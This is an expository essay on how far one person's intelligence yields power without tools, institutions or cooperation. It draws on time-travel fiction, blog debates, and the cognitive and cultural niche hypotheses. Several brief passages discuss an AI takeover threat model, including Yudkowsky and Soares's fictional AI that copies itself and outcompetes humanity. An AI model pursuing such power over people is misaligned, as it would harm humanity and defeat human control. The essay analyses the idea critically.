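# How far one person's intelligence turns into power without tools, institutions or cooperation

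## The question and its terms

The lone time traveller is a thought experiment about where human power comes from. Someone from the present arrives in an earlier society, or in an uninhabited prehistoric landscape, with only their memory, wits and clothes. The question is whether they would come to rule the place, merely survive, or die. Novelists have used the idea since the nineteenth century, and economists and bloggers took it up in the 2000s. People who attribute human power to reasoning tend to expect the traveller to succeed. Others attribute it to accumulated culture and cooperation, and expect little from one person cut off from both. A third group thinks a small advantage would be enough for anyone able to win allies.

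In 2020, the AI researcher Katja Grace asked on her blog, world spirit sock puppet, whether a person sent back a thousand years or so could gain more social power than they have now. Some people she knew were discussing a much bolder claim, that certain humans would have a chance of taking over the world, which she found implausible. Most people in 2020 had hardly any power over others, so a traveller who became steward to a minor lord in 1200 would have gained power, whereas taking over the world would require armies on several continents. The reader who defended the takeover claim at most length was thinking of artificial intelligence, and thought an advanced system could likewise start with few resources and a modest lead over its rivals.

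### What the traveller brings and lacks

A marketing professor put the barest version of the problem to the economist Tyler Cowen. He wanted survival tips in case he landed without warning somewhere in France, the Low Countries or Germany around the year 1000, with only the clothes he was wearing and what he knew. Cowen replied in the Marginal Revolution post *Time travel back to 1000 A.D* (2008) that the professor had better have a strong back and should hope he was wearing a gold wedding band. He should keep his mouth shut, find someone to look after him for a few days or weeks, and then look for work with the local church. Quantum mechanics would not help him, and nobody would understand the notation of a proof. "Your marginal product is quite low," Cowen told him, meaning that a household or workshop would produce little more with him than without him, even if he learned the language.

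Such a time-displaced person does bring intelligence, which here means the ability to reason, plan, learn and solve new problems. Carried knowledge is separate. It means whatever the newcomer remembers on arrival, with no books, devices or colleagues to fill the gaps. A reader of Grace's blog argued that mathematics is the knowledge that keeps its value best, because a person can remember it and use it without depending on the tools available. Someone who explained cells or atoms to the people of 1200 would have no microscope to convince them with, and might not live to see the theory accepted.

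Preparation also changes the problem. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting at Marginal Revolution, thought a traveller with a year's warning might stand a chance, but that without warning, anyone who lacked a strong back would be in a pretty hopeless position. In a year, a traveller could learn some Latin, practise smelting and memorise a list of eclipses. A prepared traveller therefore takes selected modern knowledge into the past, so the result is weaker evidence of what an ordinary clever person could do.

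The traveller also loses tools, the tools that made them, and the firms, banks, courts and universities that turn an idea into an income. Another of Cowen's readers warned that an inventor without a noble patron would lose the invention to the first official who wanted it and the profits to the tax collectors. The loss of helpers may be the most serious. One commenter on Grace's post argued that the difference between being alone and having two dozen companions is greater than the difference between having two dozen and a million. Grace also imagined the whole society of 2020 landing in 1200 with all its experts. She thought even that society might fail, because people who know how to make modern goods with modern tools may have no idea how to make them with medieval ones. A single traveller, who very likely cannot draw a bicycle from memory, would be at a much greater disadvantage.

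### Why reasoning and knowledge need separate tests

Mark Twain's 1889 novel shows how easy it is to confuse the traveller's two advantages, carried knowledge and reasoning. In *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court, Part 1*, Hank Morgan, head superintendent of a Connecticut arms factory, finds himself in Camelot in the year 528. He expects to "boss the whole country inside of three months" because, he says, he has a start of thirteen hundred years over the best-educated man in the kingdom, which is a claim about knowledge. In *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court, Part 2*, he calls himself "a master intelligence among intellectual moles", which is a claim about reasoning. He undercuts this claim in the same chapter by admitting that in the twentieth century he would be foreman of a factory, and that a net dragged down any street there would bring up a hundred better men.

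A commenter at Marginal Revolution had the sounder view that the traveller need not be smarter than anyone in the year 1000, and only stands on the shoulders of taller people. Grace similarly described a twenty-year-old in 2020 as much better equipped intellectually than a ninety-year-old in 1200 who had spent a whole life thinking.

Two kinds of comparison can separate the effects of intelligence and carried knowledge. The first is between people who know the same things but differ in how well they reason. Every past society had a cleverest member, brought up on the same knowledge as the neighbours, and this comparison looks at what that person gained by being cleverer. The second is between the locals and a newcomer of ordinary ability who knows something they do not, such as a shipwrecked sailor or a foreign craftsman. The success of a brilliant modern engineer in the past would not show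 how much either advantage mattered, because the engineer would have both.

The separation is never perfect. A person needs intelligence to turn a half-remembered principle into a working device, and intelligence affects how fast a newcomer picks up the language or learns which plants are poisonous, so a fair test of intelligence has to allow time for learning.

### A definition that settles the question in advance

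Power means the ability to bring about what one wants. It can be power over nature, as when someone gets a winter's food out of a forest, or power over other people, as when someone gets a village to build a wall. A popular definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of situations, is almost the same. If the thought experiment used both definitions, we could not use it to learn how far intelligence turns into power, because the most powerful person would be the most intelligent by definition. A traveller who became king would count as clever and one who starved as dim, whatever either of them knew or did. A six-year-old who inherited a throne would become more intelligent by inheriting it.

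We can test whether intelligence leads to power only if we judge intelligence by something other than worldly results, such as how well a person handles unfamiliar problems. Defining it as skill at abstract puzzles would be too narrow, because the observation that few mathematicians become kings would then be enough to settle the question. Intelligence here means the ability to reason, plan, learn and solve new problems, including problems about people, such as guessing what a suspicious headman wants and planning around it. It excludes inherited rank, good looks, luck and a recognised claim to office, any of which can bring power to someone who reasons badly.

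### Where the traveller lands, and what counts as success

In an empty landscape, the traveller faces no human threats but has nobody to learn from, and the only power to be gained is power over nature. A band of foragers, people who live by hunting and gathering, would provide teachers and companions who know the habitat, but they could also kill a stranger. A farming state with metalworking has smiths, stored grain, writing and a ruler with money to spend, so a newcomer who wins the ruler's support can draw on the work of thousands. It also has priests, officials and soldiers who may oppose the newcomer to protect their own positions.

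The starting date also matters, but readers of Grace's blog disagreed about how. One thought conquest would be harder the earlier one started, mainly because slower transport would put most of the world out of reach. It might take twenty years from 1700 but two hundred, longer than a lifetime, from the Stone Age. Another thought an earlier start would be easier, as long as the locals already worked metal, because a king in 1700 would soon hear of the newcomer's inventions and find a way to copy them.

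Success also needs grading, from surviving, to living better than the locals, to leading a group, to ruling a region or more. The readers who answered Cowen at Marginal Revolution covered the whole range. One expected disease or angry peasants to kill the traveller within three days. Others thought he would do better than his neighbours by brewing with clean vessels or by keeping books in Arabic numerals, which few Europeans yet knew. A sceptic objected that medieval traders and fighters had spent years or decades at their work, and that a modern amateur would beat them at nothing except perhaps arithmetic. In the most ambitious plan, the traveller would pose as a nobleman's son robbed on pilgrimage, impress the clergy with long division, get to a lord's court, build him a trebuchet (a large stone-throwing siege engine), and go on to raise an army that nobody in the eleventh century could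 stop.

Cowen doubted that he would ever live better than the locals. In a follow-up quoted on the economics site Econlib, he guessed that London in 1700 would not be much easier for him than the year 1000, and that he would end up earning a subsistence wage, which is just enough to keep a worker alive. The Econlib writer thought even this was too hopeful, because such a wage covers only about two-thirds of the calories that modern people are used to, and a host family would have to turn him out for eating too much.

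Some levels do not exist in some settings. An empty landscape has no locals to outdo and no group to lead. Among foragers, a newcomer might come to lead a band of thirty while eating exactly what everyone else eats. Ruling is a matter of degree. A reader of Grace's blog pointed out that the Roman Empire left a good deal to local rulers, so a conqueror who wants only taxes and conscripts needs far less control than one with complicated plans for the world.

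### Three stories

Fiction writers posed the question long before bloggers did, and each largely decided the outcome by choosing what the traveller would find on arrival.

Twain's Hank Morgan gains power over people before he has built anything. A knight captures him within minutes, and at King Arthur's court he is condemned to die at noon on 21 June. Twain has him happen to know that a total eclipse will begin that day at three minutes past twelve. Morgan threatens to blot out the sun and becomes the king's chief minister. He can then build his machinery because the office gives him armourers to make a lightning rod and wires, mines that belong to the crown, and agents who search the country for bright young people. In four years his trained men grow from a dozen to a thousand, working in hidden factories. Morgan himself credits "the resources of a kingdom".

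Twain's traveller succeeds for some years, but acceptance comes less easily to him. The nation admires and fears him as a crowd admires and fears a menagerie elephant, but nobody respects him because he has no pedigree. He also concedes that the Church is a little stronger than he and the king put together, and at the end of the novel it turns the country against him. He and a few dozen loyal boys slaughter an army of knights with Gatling guns and electrified wire, then fall sick behind a wall of corpses.

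L. Sprague de Camp's *Lest Darkness Fall*, published in a magazine in 1939 and as a book in 1941, relies less on terror than on a well-chosen time traveller. Lightning carries Martin Padway from Rome in 1938 to Rome in 535. He speaks Latin and has read the main history of the war about to start there. Rome is also a working commercial city. A banker lends Padway the money for a still, and Padway sells brandy, teaches the clerks double-entry bookkeeping, and then builds a printing press and a signalling telegraph. The novelist Jo Walton, reviewing the book in *Has Queen Amalasuntha Been Assassinated Yet?* (2008), found all this "just about credible" for 1941, when a man who had used a printing press could have improvised one. She did not think someone who had used a computer and a laser printer could do the same, and she noticed that later writers sent more people, such as a small group of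 soldiers, the island of Nantucket or a whole American town.

De Camp lets some of Padway's projects fail. Cannon are more trouble than they are worth, and Rome does not have enough parchment for a regular newspaper. Padway wins his battles with foreknowledge and faster messages, and he governs through Gothic rulers whom he helps onto the throne instead of making himself king. One reader of Walton's review complained that travellers in such books always seem to have exactly the information they need. Another remarked that the books would not be much good if the heroes could not thrive, which is reason enough not to estimate a real person's chances from novels.

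Critics have read Poul Anderson's short story "The Man Who Came Early" (1956) as a reply to de Camp. In it, a storm throws Gerald Roberts, an American military policeman and former engineering student, from the 1950s into Iceland in the 990s. He has his army pistol, a farmer takes him in, and the farmer's daughter falls in love with him. But he has no king to win over or treasury to spend, and he cannot do a smith's or a carpenter's work with the tools on the farm. His proposals for better ships and for cannon do not suit the way the Icelanders live.

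A mistake about custom destroys Roberts. He challenges a rival suitor to what he thinks will be a fistfight, then learns that it is a fight to the death. Wounded and losing, he shoots the man dead. The Icelanders consider this killing by sorcery, and therefore a crime. Roberts has no kin to stand by him, and his host cannot speak up without starting a blood feud, so Roberts becomes an outlaw. The dead man's clan hunts him down, and he kills several of them before his ammunition runs out.

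## The case that intelligence is the source of human power

Gerald Roberts's pistol was the most powerful thing he took to Iceland, and he was lost once it was empty. Those who think intelligence is the source of human power trace the pistol's power to intelligence too, because people had to think of guns in the first place. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned for two decades about the dangers of advanced AI, built an essay around this argument.

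### No claws, metal or money

In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines an onlooker five million years ago, when predators had teeth and claws and their prey had shells, horns and venom. Our ancestors, whom he calls the Squishy Things, had no such weapons or defenses, and no hammers, mines or smithies. The onlooker reasons that cutting stone takes steel, that no animal's body can secrete steel or get hot enough to melt metal, and that soft fingers are far too big to manipulate DNA. Each step sounds sensible, but the descendants of those animals learned to cut stone, make steel and manipulate DNA. The onlooker had considered only what the animals could do with their bodies and the objects around them, and had forgotten that they could use one thing to make another.

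Yudkowsky applies the same argument to charisma, guns and money, which other people treat as sources of power separate from intelligence. He argues that charisma comes from the brain and that people had to invent guns. To those who ask where an artificial intelligence would get money, he replies that the first humans had none and invented it. On this view, minds that started without any tools or institutions created all of them. The time-displaced person has therefore lost less than it seems, because they still have the kind of mind that produced the rest.

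The history is right about where guns and money came from, but the traveller has neither now. An unarmed genius can still lose to a dull man with a gun. Money is a harder case for Yudkowsky because, as he writes himself, it exists because we go on believing in it, and bees will not sell honey for an electronic funds transfer. Someone who invented coinage in a society without it would have only stamped pieces of metal until the neighbours agreed to accept them.

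Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its first chapter is titled "Humanity's Special Power" (*Resources for Chapter 1*, online supplement). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) paraphrases the argument as saying that intelligence made humans the dominant species and that a greater intelligence would take that position from them. The supplement's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* defines this power more exactly, as the ability to predict what will happen and to steer events towards a chosen outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans stand out for the range of situations in which they can do both, though other animals may well be better at particular tasks, as an octopus may be at controlling eight arms.

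*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the magazine Reason, objects that this definition assumes its conclusion. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a journey time but can't clear the traffic. The objection is partly unfair, because Yudkowsky and Soares use "steering" to mean mental work such as planning, design and choosing between actions, which a person can do without any machinery. But it does apply to anyone who judges steering by how events turn out, because that again makes power part of the definition of intelligence.

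Yudkowsky and Soares's clearest example of thinking that makes up for a lack of means is chess. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, could give up a rook, one of his strongest pieces, and still beat almost anyone who was not a master. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* suggests gauging how much better he is by the number of pieces he must give up to make the game roughly even. The lone traveller is like a player who has given up nearly every piece. However, a player with only a king cannot checkmate anybody. Carlsen has also studied the game since childhood, so his wins do not show how much he owes to reasoning rather than knowledge. Villagers, unlike chess pieces, may also refuse to do what the traveller wants.

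### Outwitting plants and animals

Yudkowsky admits that scientists may not agree on how intelligence works. The cognitive niche hypothesis describes one way it could have given an unarmed ape power over nature. The term comes from Tooby and DeVore (1987), in *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution Through Strategic Modeling*, and the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) set out the idea at greater length in *The Cognitive Niche*. Pinker was responding to Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Wallace thought that foraging peoples had brains nearly as good as a philosopher's but no use for that ability, and concluded that some superior intelligence had guided human evolution. Pinker replies that foraging takes a great deal of reasoning.

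The hypothesis starts from the fact that almost everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that does better by keeping it. Natural selection therefore favours defences. Animals evolve speed, stealth or armour, and plants, which cannot run away, evolve poisons, irritants and bitter tastes. The eaters evolve sharper weapons and livers that break down the poisons, which favours better defences. Both sides improve only over many generations, as some individuals leave more offspring than others. If a person learns to wash out a plant's poison, the plant cannot develop a new one within its lifetime.

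A person who reasons can develop new ways to catch prey much faster than evolution can. Someone who understands how a deer moves can set a snare across its path, see why it failed and set a better one the next day. Tooby and DeVore called such methods "surprise" attacks, because nothing in the prey's evolutionary past has prepared it for them. They also pointed out that an evolved attack has to be an improvement at every intermediate stage. A person can take several steps that are useless in themselves, such as stripping bark, twisting it into cord and digging a pit, because they foresee the result. There are endless possible sequences of actions, and most do no good or do harm, so flexibility alone would not be enough. People use a mental model of cause and effect to pick out the few worth trying.

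Tooby and DeVore thought this had opened up thousands of new foods, including burrowing animals, tubers, bone marrow, shellfish and plants that are safe only after treatment. Pinker adds that people cook, soak, ferment, peel and crush plants to remove toxins, extract poisons to use themselves, and fan out to drive game together. He thinks the Inuit owe their life in the Arctic much more to parkas, kayaks, igloos and harpoons than to any evolved tolerance for cold. Pinker, Tooby and DeVore all connect the speed of human invention with the extinctions that followed when people entered new habitats. People without farming, metal or writing already had a good deal of power over nature.

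Pinker's longest example is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon saw among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. Armadillos live several feet underground in burrows with several entrances. The hunters know a burrow is occupied when a particular cloud of insects hangs over the entrance. They burn crust from old termite nests there, which smolders slowly with thick smoke, and fan the smoke inside. They find the other entrances by looking for rising smoke, and seal them with earth. Then they put their ears to the ground, listen for movement, and dig. Once, after they had dug several holes without success, a man tore down a vine, knotted the end, pushed it along the burrow and twirled it. His companions heard the knot knocking underground and marked the place. He broke the vine off at the entrance and laid it along the surface to show where the burrow ran, and they found the armadillo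 with the next hole.

Pinker notes that the hunters inherited some of this reasoning and improvised the rest. The hunt helps us judge the traveller's prospects because we can roughly tell the two apart. A quick-witted stranger might well have thought of using the vine, but probably would not have known what the insects meant or which fuel to burn, and so would not have found an occupied burrow in the first place. The vine also worked only because other people listened while one man turned it.

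### The work that language and cooperation do

Pinker says that language makes know-how easy to acquire, because a listener does not have to repeat the speaker's mistakes and lucky accidents. He adds that grammar lets people describe things that have never come up before. If a speaker has about ten choices for each word, there are about 10^20 possible twenty-word sentences, each with its own meaning. A hunter can report where the herd went this morning, explain how to make a poison safe, or promise a share of the meat in return for help.

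Language also makes a discovery more valuable, because it lets people share what they know. If I give you a fish, I no longer have it, but if I teach you to fish, we can both do it. Economists call something that can be shared without loss a nonrival good. Know-how takes little effort to pass on and may feed the receiver for life, which makes it ideal for trading favours over time with people who are not relatives. Pinker thinks this gave early humans both a reason to cooperate and a means of doing so. Such cooperation needs a memory for who did what, along with feelings such as gratitude, anger and guilt that reward partners and punish cheats. Language both encourages cooperation and depends on it, since nobody gains by informing an enemy.

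Pinker thinks know-how, language and cooperation evolved together, each making the other two more valuable, so he does not attribute human power to reasoning alone. He describes modern science, governments and the press as the same abilities on a larger scale. Tooby and DeVore go further, suggesting that gibbons and orangutans, which they class as solitary, may have stayed out of the cognitive niche partly because they lack a group, which would make finding things out easier and more rewarding. If they are right, a person alone in an empty landscape is in the conditions where intelligence is least useful.

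Such a person would also be starting late. Pinker cites data from the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan showing that men in hunter-gatherer societies eat more than they bring home until they are 18 and do not reach their peak output until 32, even though they grow up among experts.

The hypothesis explains many odd human traits with one idea, and nobody doubts that traps and cooking work. But Pinker concedes that humans are too unusual for a statistical test across species. He proposes looking instead for signs of natural selection in genes that affect intelligence, language or sociability. Finding them would support his combined account but wouldn't show which ability mattered most. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, interviewed by Harvard Magazine (2023), holds instead that natural selection shaped the human capacity for culture directly, not as a by-product of intelligence.

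### From the species to one person

Put together, the arguments of Yudkowsky and of the cognitive niche theorists run roughly as follows:

1. Our ancestors had no natural weapons, tools or institutions that could account for their later power.
2. They did have far more intelligence than other animals.
3. Intelligence can defeat defences that change only by evolution, and it can produce tools, weapons and institutions.
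4. Intelligence is therefore the source of our species' power.
5. A sufficiently intelligent person would therefore become powerful, even starting with nothing.

The conclusion about the species is plausible if "intelligence" also includes the talents for language and cooperation. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word that broadly. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, they agree that nerds do not run the world, and explain that by intelligence they mean "the property that separates humans from mice", which includes an orator's power to move a crowd and a soldier's aim with a rifle.

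This makes the claim about our species easier to defend but gives the traveller little help, because everyone else in the village also has the property that separates humans from mice. The traveller has the usual human advantage over a deer or a poisonous root, but only the much smaller difference between one person and another to use against a suspicious headman. How much power such a difference brings is a separate question, which Yudkowsky approached through the growth of machine intelligence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

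Even for power over nature, inferring one person's power from the species' power leaves out how a species makes its discoveries. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an ordinary person has one chance in 10,000 of making an important discovery in a lifetime. A population of 100,000 would then make about ten in each generation. If people passed them all on, they would have about a thousand after a hundred generations, or roughly 2,500 years. If each discovery was lost when its discoverer died, they would never have more than about ten at once. A person living alone who was ten times as inventive as an ordinary person would still have only one chance in a thousand of making a single discovery in a lifetime, and would have no one to pass it on to.

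The figures are invented, but they show why a species can do what its cleverest member cannot. The species has more time, more people and a way to keep what it learns. The economist Brad DeLong calls humanity an "anthology intelligence" for this reason, meaning that its intelligence is collective and builds up over generations. A lone genius with a good model of cause and effect would do better than chance and, because discoveries differ greatly in difficulty, might make several easy ones. But no plausible advantage in intelligence would make up for the loss of 100,000 colleagues and a hundred generations.

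Yudkowsky and Soares give their imagined AI much of what the traveller lacks. In their book's fictional story, as AI Frontiers summarises it, an AI about as intelligent as a "moderately genius human" outcompetes humanity. But it can also copy itself almost instantly, its copies all work towards one goal, and it thinks much faster than people do and never rests. A human with the same intelligence would have one body and perhaps forty working years.

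### The long wait before farming

Human prehistory offers a rough test of how quickly intelligence turns into power. Anatomically modern humans, whose skeletons and brain sizes fall within today's range, existed by about 200,000 years ago, and the first farmers lived about 12,000 years ago. For well over 100,000 years, people built much like us lived by foraging. Each of those thousands of generations had its cleverest members, but none of them founded a lasting farming village or a kingdom.

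Skulls do not show how well people reasoned, and part of the delay in farming may have come from minds that were not yet quite like ours. That cannot explain all of it, because people had crossed open sea to Australia by 50,000 years ago, which took planning and boats, and nearly 40,000 more years passed before anyone farmed. Climate is a better explanation. The last ice age was colder and drier than the period since, with abrupt swings that would have ruined many harvests. After it ended, people in the Middle East, China, Mexico and several other places took up farming independently within a few thousand years. If farming had depended on a rare genius, we would not expect so many separate beginnings so close together. It seems that clever people had been around all along but could do little to start farming until conditions allowed.

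Defenders of intelligence can say that the wait was short by evolutionary standards. Yudkowsky's onlooker, used to the pace of evolution, expected nothing new from the Squishy Things in under ten million years. In their book, he and Soares observe that humans were walking on the Moon before any other species had mastered fire. This is a fair reply when the subject is the species, but the wait is still too long for a person with forty years left to live.

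They have a better reply, which is that the first steps were hard. Pinker stresses that people do not take naturally to abstract reasoning. In most times and places they have had exact words only for "one", "two" and "many", and their untaught ideas about motion resemble a medieval theory more than Newton's. To get further, people had to stretch mental habits that had evolved for other purposes. But Pinker writes that everyone can learn the parts of modern knowledge, even though only some people managed to invent them. On this account, the long wait shows how rare discoveries are, and the time-displaced person has already learned the results. They know that it is worth sowing seed and keeping the best of the crop, that certain rocks yield metal when heated with charcoal, and that dirty water spreads disease, so they need not spend a lifetime on ideas that lead nowhere.

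The reply works, but it weakens the theory it defends, because the traveller skips the wait by using knowledge they already have. A person of average intelligence who had paid attention at school would have the same head start, even over a genius born in the Stone Age. Knowing which steps work also doesn't shorten the slow ones. Early farmers took many centuries to turn wild cereals into dependable crops. A traveller who knew which plants to select could go faster, but would still get only one harvest a year to select from.

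## The case that power comes from accumulated culture and cooperation

A traveller who knows that it is worth sowing seed and smelting ore relies on discoveries that other people made and passed on. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that the same is true of nearly everything people need to know, even in the simplest foraging societies. Replying to Pinker, Tooby and other cognitive niche theorists, they accept that the average person is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning, reasoning about causes and guessing what others think. But they argue that nobody is nearly clever enough to work out alone everything that life in a single habitat requires. According to their cultural niche hypothesis, people manage because they learn from one another and build on what they learn.

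### A winter on King William Island

Boyd and colleagues ask readers to imagine being marooned in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where temperatures in the winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The first need is clothing. The Inuit there made theirs from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and stretched, scraped and moistened the skins until they were soft. They sewed them with thread twisted from caribou sinew, using bone needles so fine that the holes were narrower than the thread. There are no trees to burn, so they carved lamps from soapstone and burned seal fat on a moss wick. To get the fat, a hunter had to find a hole in the sea ice where a seal came up to breathe, fix a bit of down over it, stand motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours, and strike with a harpoon when the down moved.

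Bows were harder still to make. The Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler, so their bows had to be short, and a short bow is likely to break if its maker simply thickens it for more power. They made the limbs thin and tapering, curved them backwards, and lashed a web of sinew along the side that stretches when the archer draws. Boyd and colleagues don't describe kayaks, dog sleds, sun goggles or most of what a traveller must know about ice, but they ask whether the reader could have worked all this out unaided and answer, "We don't think so." They point to stranded European expeditions, whose members were as intelligent as the Inuit but often died in places where the Inuit lived well.

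The Arctic is an extreme case, and a person alone in a warm place with plenty of food would need to know less. But some basic skills are hard to invent anywhere. Henrich (2009), in *Why societies vary in their rates of innovation*, points out that some isolated foraging peoples forgot how to start a fire.

A cognitive niche theorist can accept that no single person could invent the whole Inuit way of life, and reply that many clever people invented it a piece at a time. The actual disagreement is about how the pieces arose.

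### How small changes add up

Boyd and colleagues think that the ease of passing on know-how, which Pinker stresses, cannot by itself explain how a population's knowledge grows. If copying only saves effort, copiers do well while they are rare, because they copy people who have tested things for themselves. As their numbers grow, most of them end up copying other copiers, and the information gets older at each step. When game animals move or the climate shifts, they are left with methods that suited another place or an earlier time. Copying keeps spreading until copiers do no better than people who learn for themselves, and the whole population then does only as well as it did before anyone copied.

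Copying therefore helps a population only if it also improves the knowledge available to copy. People can improve it by trusting their own judgement when the evidence is clear and copying others when it is not. For example, a hunter who happens to see which colour of ice gives way after a thaw has learned something reliable, and everyone who missed it can copy the hunter.

Copying also preserves small improvements. A small random change to a decent bow has about an even chance of making it better, whereas a large one will almost certainly make it worse, so tinkering is much easier than designing a bow from scratch. Human learners start from the best bow they can find, but in a species that cannot copy, the improvements are lost when the tinkerer dies and the young have to start over.

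Finally, people can copy whoever is most successful and combine features from different models. An Inuit man might copy the shape of a bow from the best bowmaker in his own community and the sinew plaiting from the best hunter in a neighbouring one. The result could be better than any bow of the previous generation "without anyone inventing anything new". He need not know which features matter, because copying an irrelevant one, such as the colour, does no harm. Over many generations, this selection and recombination produce cumulative culture.

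Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) criticizes Henrich for doing little to demystify the phrase "cultural evolution". The criticism is fair for most ancient tools, because nobody recorded who tried what, but we do have such a record for the West Greenland kayak keel. Hunters there could not use guns from a kayak because it veered off course as soon as they stopped paddling to aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his boat, which failed. He then fastened a half-sunken wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose, but younger hunters copied it. Embarrassed by their crude versions, they hid them below the waterline and found that a hidden plate kept the kayak steady. Fifty years of small improvements led to the modern form.

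This case gives some support to both hypotheses. Reimer saw a problem, reasoned about it and borrowed an idea from another kind of boat, much as Pinker would expect. But his imitators arrived at the working version by accident, and they copied him partly because he was a respected hunter.

Henrich explains famous inventions in the same way. James Watt built his steam engine after repairing a 57-year-old Newcomen engine, and Edison's light bulb improved on many that other inventors had patented since 1841. Several people often reach the same discovery at about the same time, as with the telephone and natural selection, because the ingredients are already available. Such coincidences suggest that no particular genius was indispensable, but they don't show whether the discovery required someone of that ability.

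Henrich also lists useful things that whole peoples failed to invent. New Guinea's archers never put feathers on their arrows, the Inca ran an empire without writing, and only India and the Maya invented zero. Each of those societies had clever members and centuries to think. The list is evidence against the power of raw intelligence, but it also suggests that the traveller would have an advantage from already knowing about inventions such as zero.

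### Practices that work without an explanation

People often don't know why their customs work, which suggests that they did not reason their way to them. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, describes traditional recipes from the Americas that add wood ash to cornmeal. Ash is alkaline and releases the niacin in maize, a vitamin that the body cannot otherwise get from it. People who live mainly on untreated maize can develop pellagra, a disease that affects the skin, gut and mind. When researchers asked the cooks about the ash, the cooks said that it was just their custom and that the dish did not need it.

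An intelligent newcomer who heard this answer might reasonably leave the ash out. The illness would come only later, with little to connect it to the missing ash. Badly processed manioc, a starchy root, takes even longer to cause noticeable harm. Collins (2016), in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, describes how South Americans remove the cyanide from bitter manioc by grating, scraping, washing and boiling it, then leaving it to stand. The Portuguese took the plant to West Africa without the method. People there have suffered cyanide poisoning for centuries, because the harm appears only after years of eating manioc and is hard to trace to its cause. Some groups have since developed their own ways of processing it, but these are spreading slowly.

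Boyd and colleagues give another example from Fiji, where women avoid certain sea creatures during pregnancy and while breastfeeding. Many of the forbidden species contain toxins. The women share these taboos but give quite different reasons for them, and they learn them from other women they respect. Experiments suggest that this willingness to copy starts early. When an adult opens a puzzle box using some steps that are plainly unnecessary, children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones and get the reward more efficiently. Skipping steps works for the puzzle box, but copying every step would be safer when preparing maize or manioc.

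This evidence doesn't rule out that some people understood what they were doing. Ash also loosens the tough skins of the kernels, so an early cook may have had a good reason for adding it that had nothing to do with niacin. Boyd and colleagues admit that people who trust custom will adopt harmful customs along with good ones. A newcomer who doubted a custom would sometimes be right, but couldn't quickly tell when.

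### Clever loners and sociable copiers

In *The Secret of Our Success*, which Living Ideas' *Book Review* quotes at length, Henrich compares inventiveness with sociability using a simple model of two very large populations. Each of the "Geniuses" has a one in ten chance of making a certain invention in a lifetime and one friend to learn from, while each of the "Butterflies" has a one in a thousand chance and ten friends. Anyone whose friend has the invention learns it half the time.

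Let p be the chance of inventing it alone, n the number of friends, and q the share of people who end up with the invention. Each friend has it with probability q and passes it on with probability one half, so any one friend fails to supply it with probability 1 − q/2. A person goes without only by failing to invent it and failing to learn it from all n friends:

q = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q/2)^n

For the Geniuses, p is 0.1 and n is 1, so the equation becomes q = 0.1 + 0.45q and q is about 18%. For the Butterflies, p is 0.001 and n is 10, so q is about 99.9%. Henrich concludes that being social is better than being smart for anyone who wants good technology.

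The result depends heavily on the numbers, as Collins notes. Solving the same equation for other numbers of friends gives these shares:

| Friends | Inventive people (1 in 10) | Uninventive people (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 48% | 6% |
| 3 | 81% | 76% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

With two friends each, only about 6% of the copiers end up with the invention, a third of the Geniuses' share with one friend. With three friends each, 76% do. An invention spreads like an infection, taking hold widely once each person who has it passes it on to more than one other person on average. When half of all attempts at learning succeed, each person needs more than two friends for that to happen. Henrich's Geniuses were far below this threshold and his Butterflies far above it, which is why the contrast was so sharp. The model also allows people to be both inventive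 and well connected, and inventive people with ten friends do best, though they lead the Butterflies by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

In his 2009 paper, Henrich worked through a version in which only one in five attempts at learning succeeds. People in two populations have the same one-in-a-thousand chance of coming up with an invention, but those in the first can learn from four people and those in the second from twelve. The invention reaches 0.4% of the first population and over 90% of the second, so a visitor would probably conclude that the second was cleverer.

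The assumption that the populations are very large matters a great deal, as Henrich himself says. In a band of 100 Butterflies, there is about a 90% chance that nobody makes the invention in a lifetime, which leaves nothing to copy. In a band of 100 Geniuses, somebody almost certainly would. A small, sociable band might therefore gain a great deal from one newcomer who already had the invention. A person alone is on the top line of the table, where a Genius is a hundred times as likely as a Butterfly to make the invention but still has a 90% chance of never making it.

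The number of friends a person can learn from also depends on cooperation. Henrich describes sharing ideas as a cooperation problem, because everyone gains if all share, but each person may do better by learning from others and keeping their own discoveries secret. Reputation and punishment can keep people sharing, but they can also enforce secrecy, as when members of a craft punish those who teach outsiders.

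### Groups that lost their tools

If large numbers of connected people keep a culture going, small, isolated groups should lose parts of it. Boyd and colleagues regard the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland as the best-documented case. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable members of the group, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found people without kayaks, bows or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. The group could not hunt caribou and caught few of the plentiful char in the local streams. Their snow houses also lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep heat in.

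In about 1862 a party of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, which suggests that they had the materials and the need all along. Their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow. Their new kayaks resembled the broad Baffin Island type rather than the slim West Greenland one, so they had evidently learned from the visitors instead of recovering the old craft.

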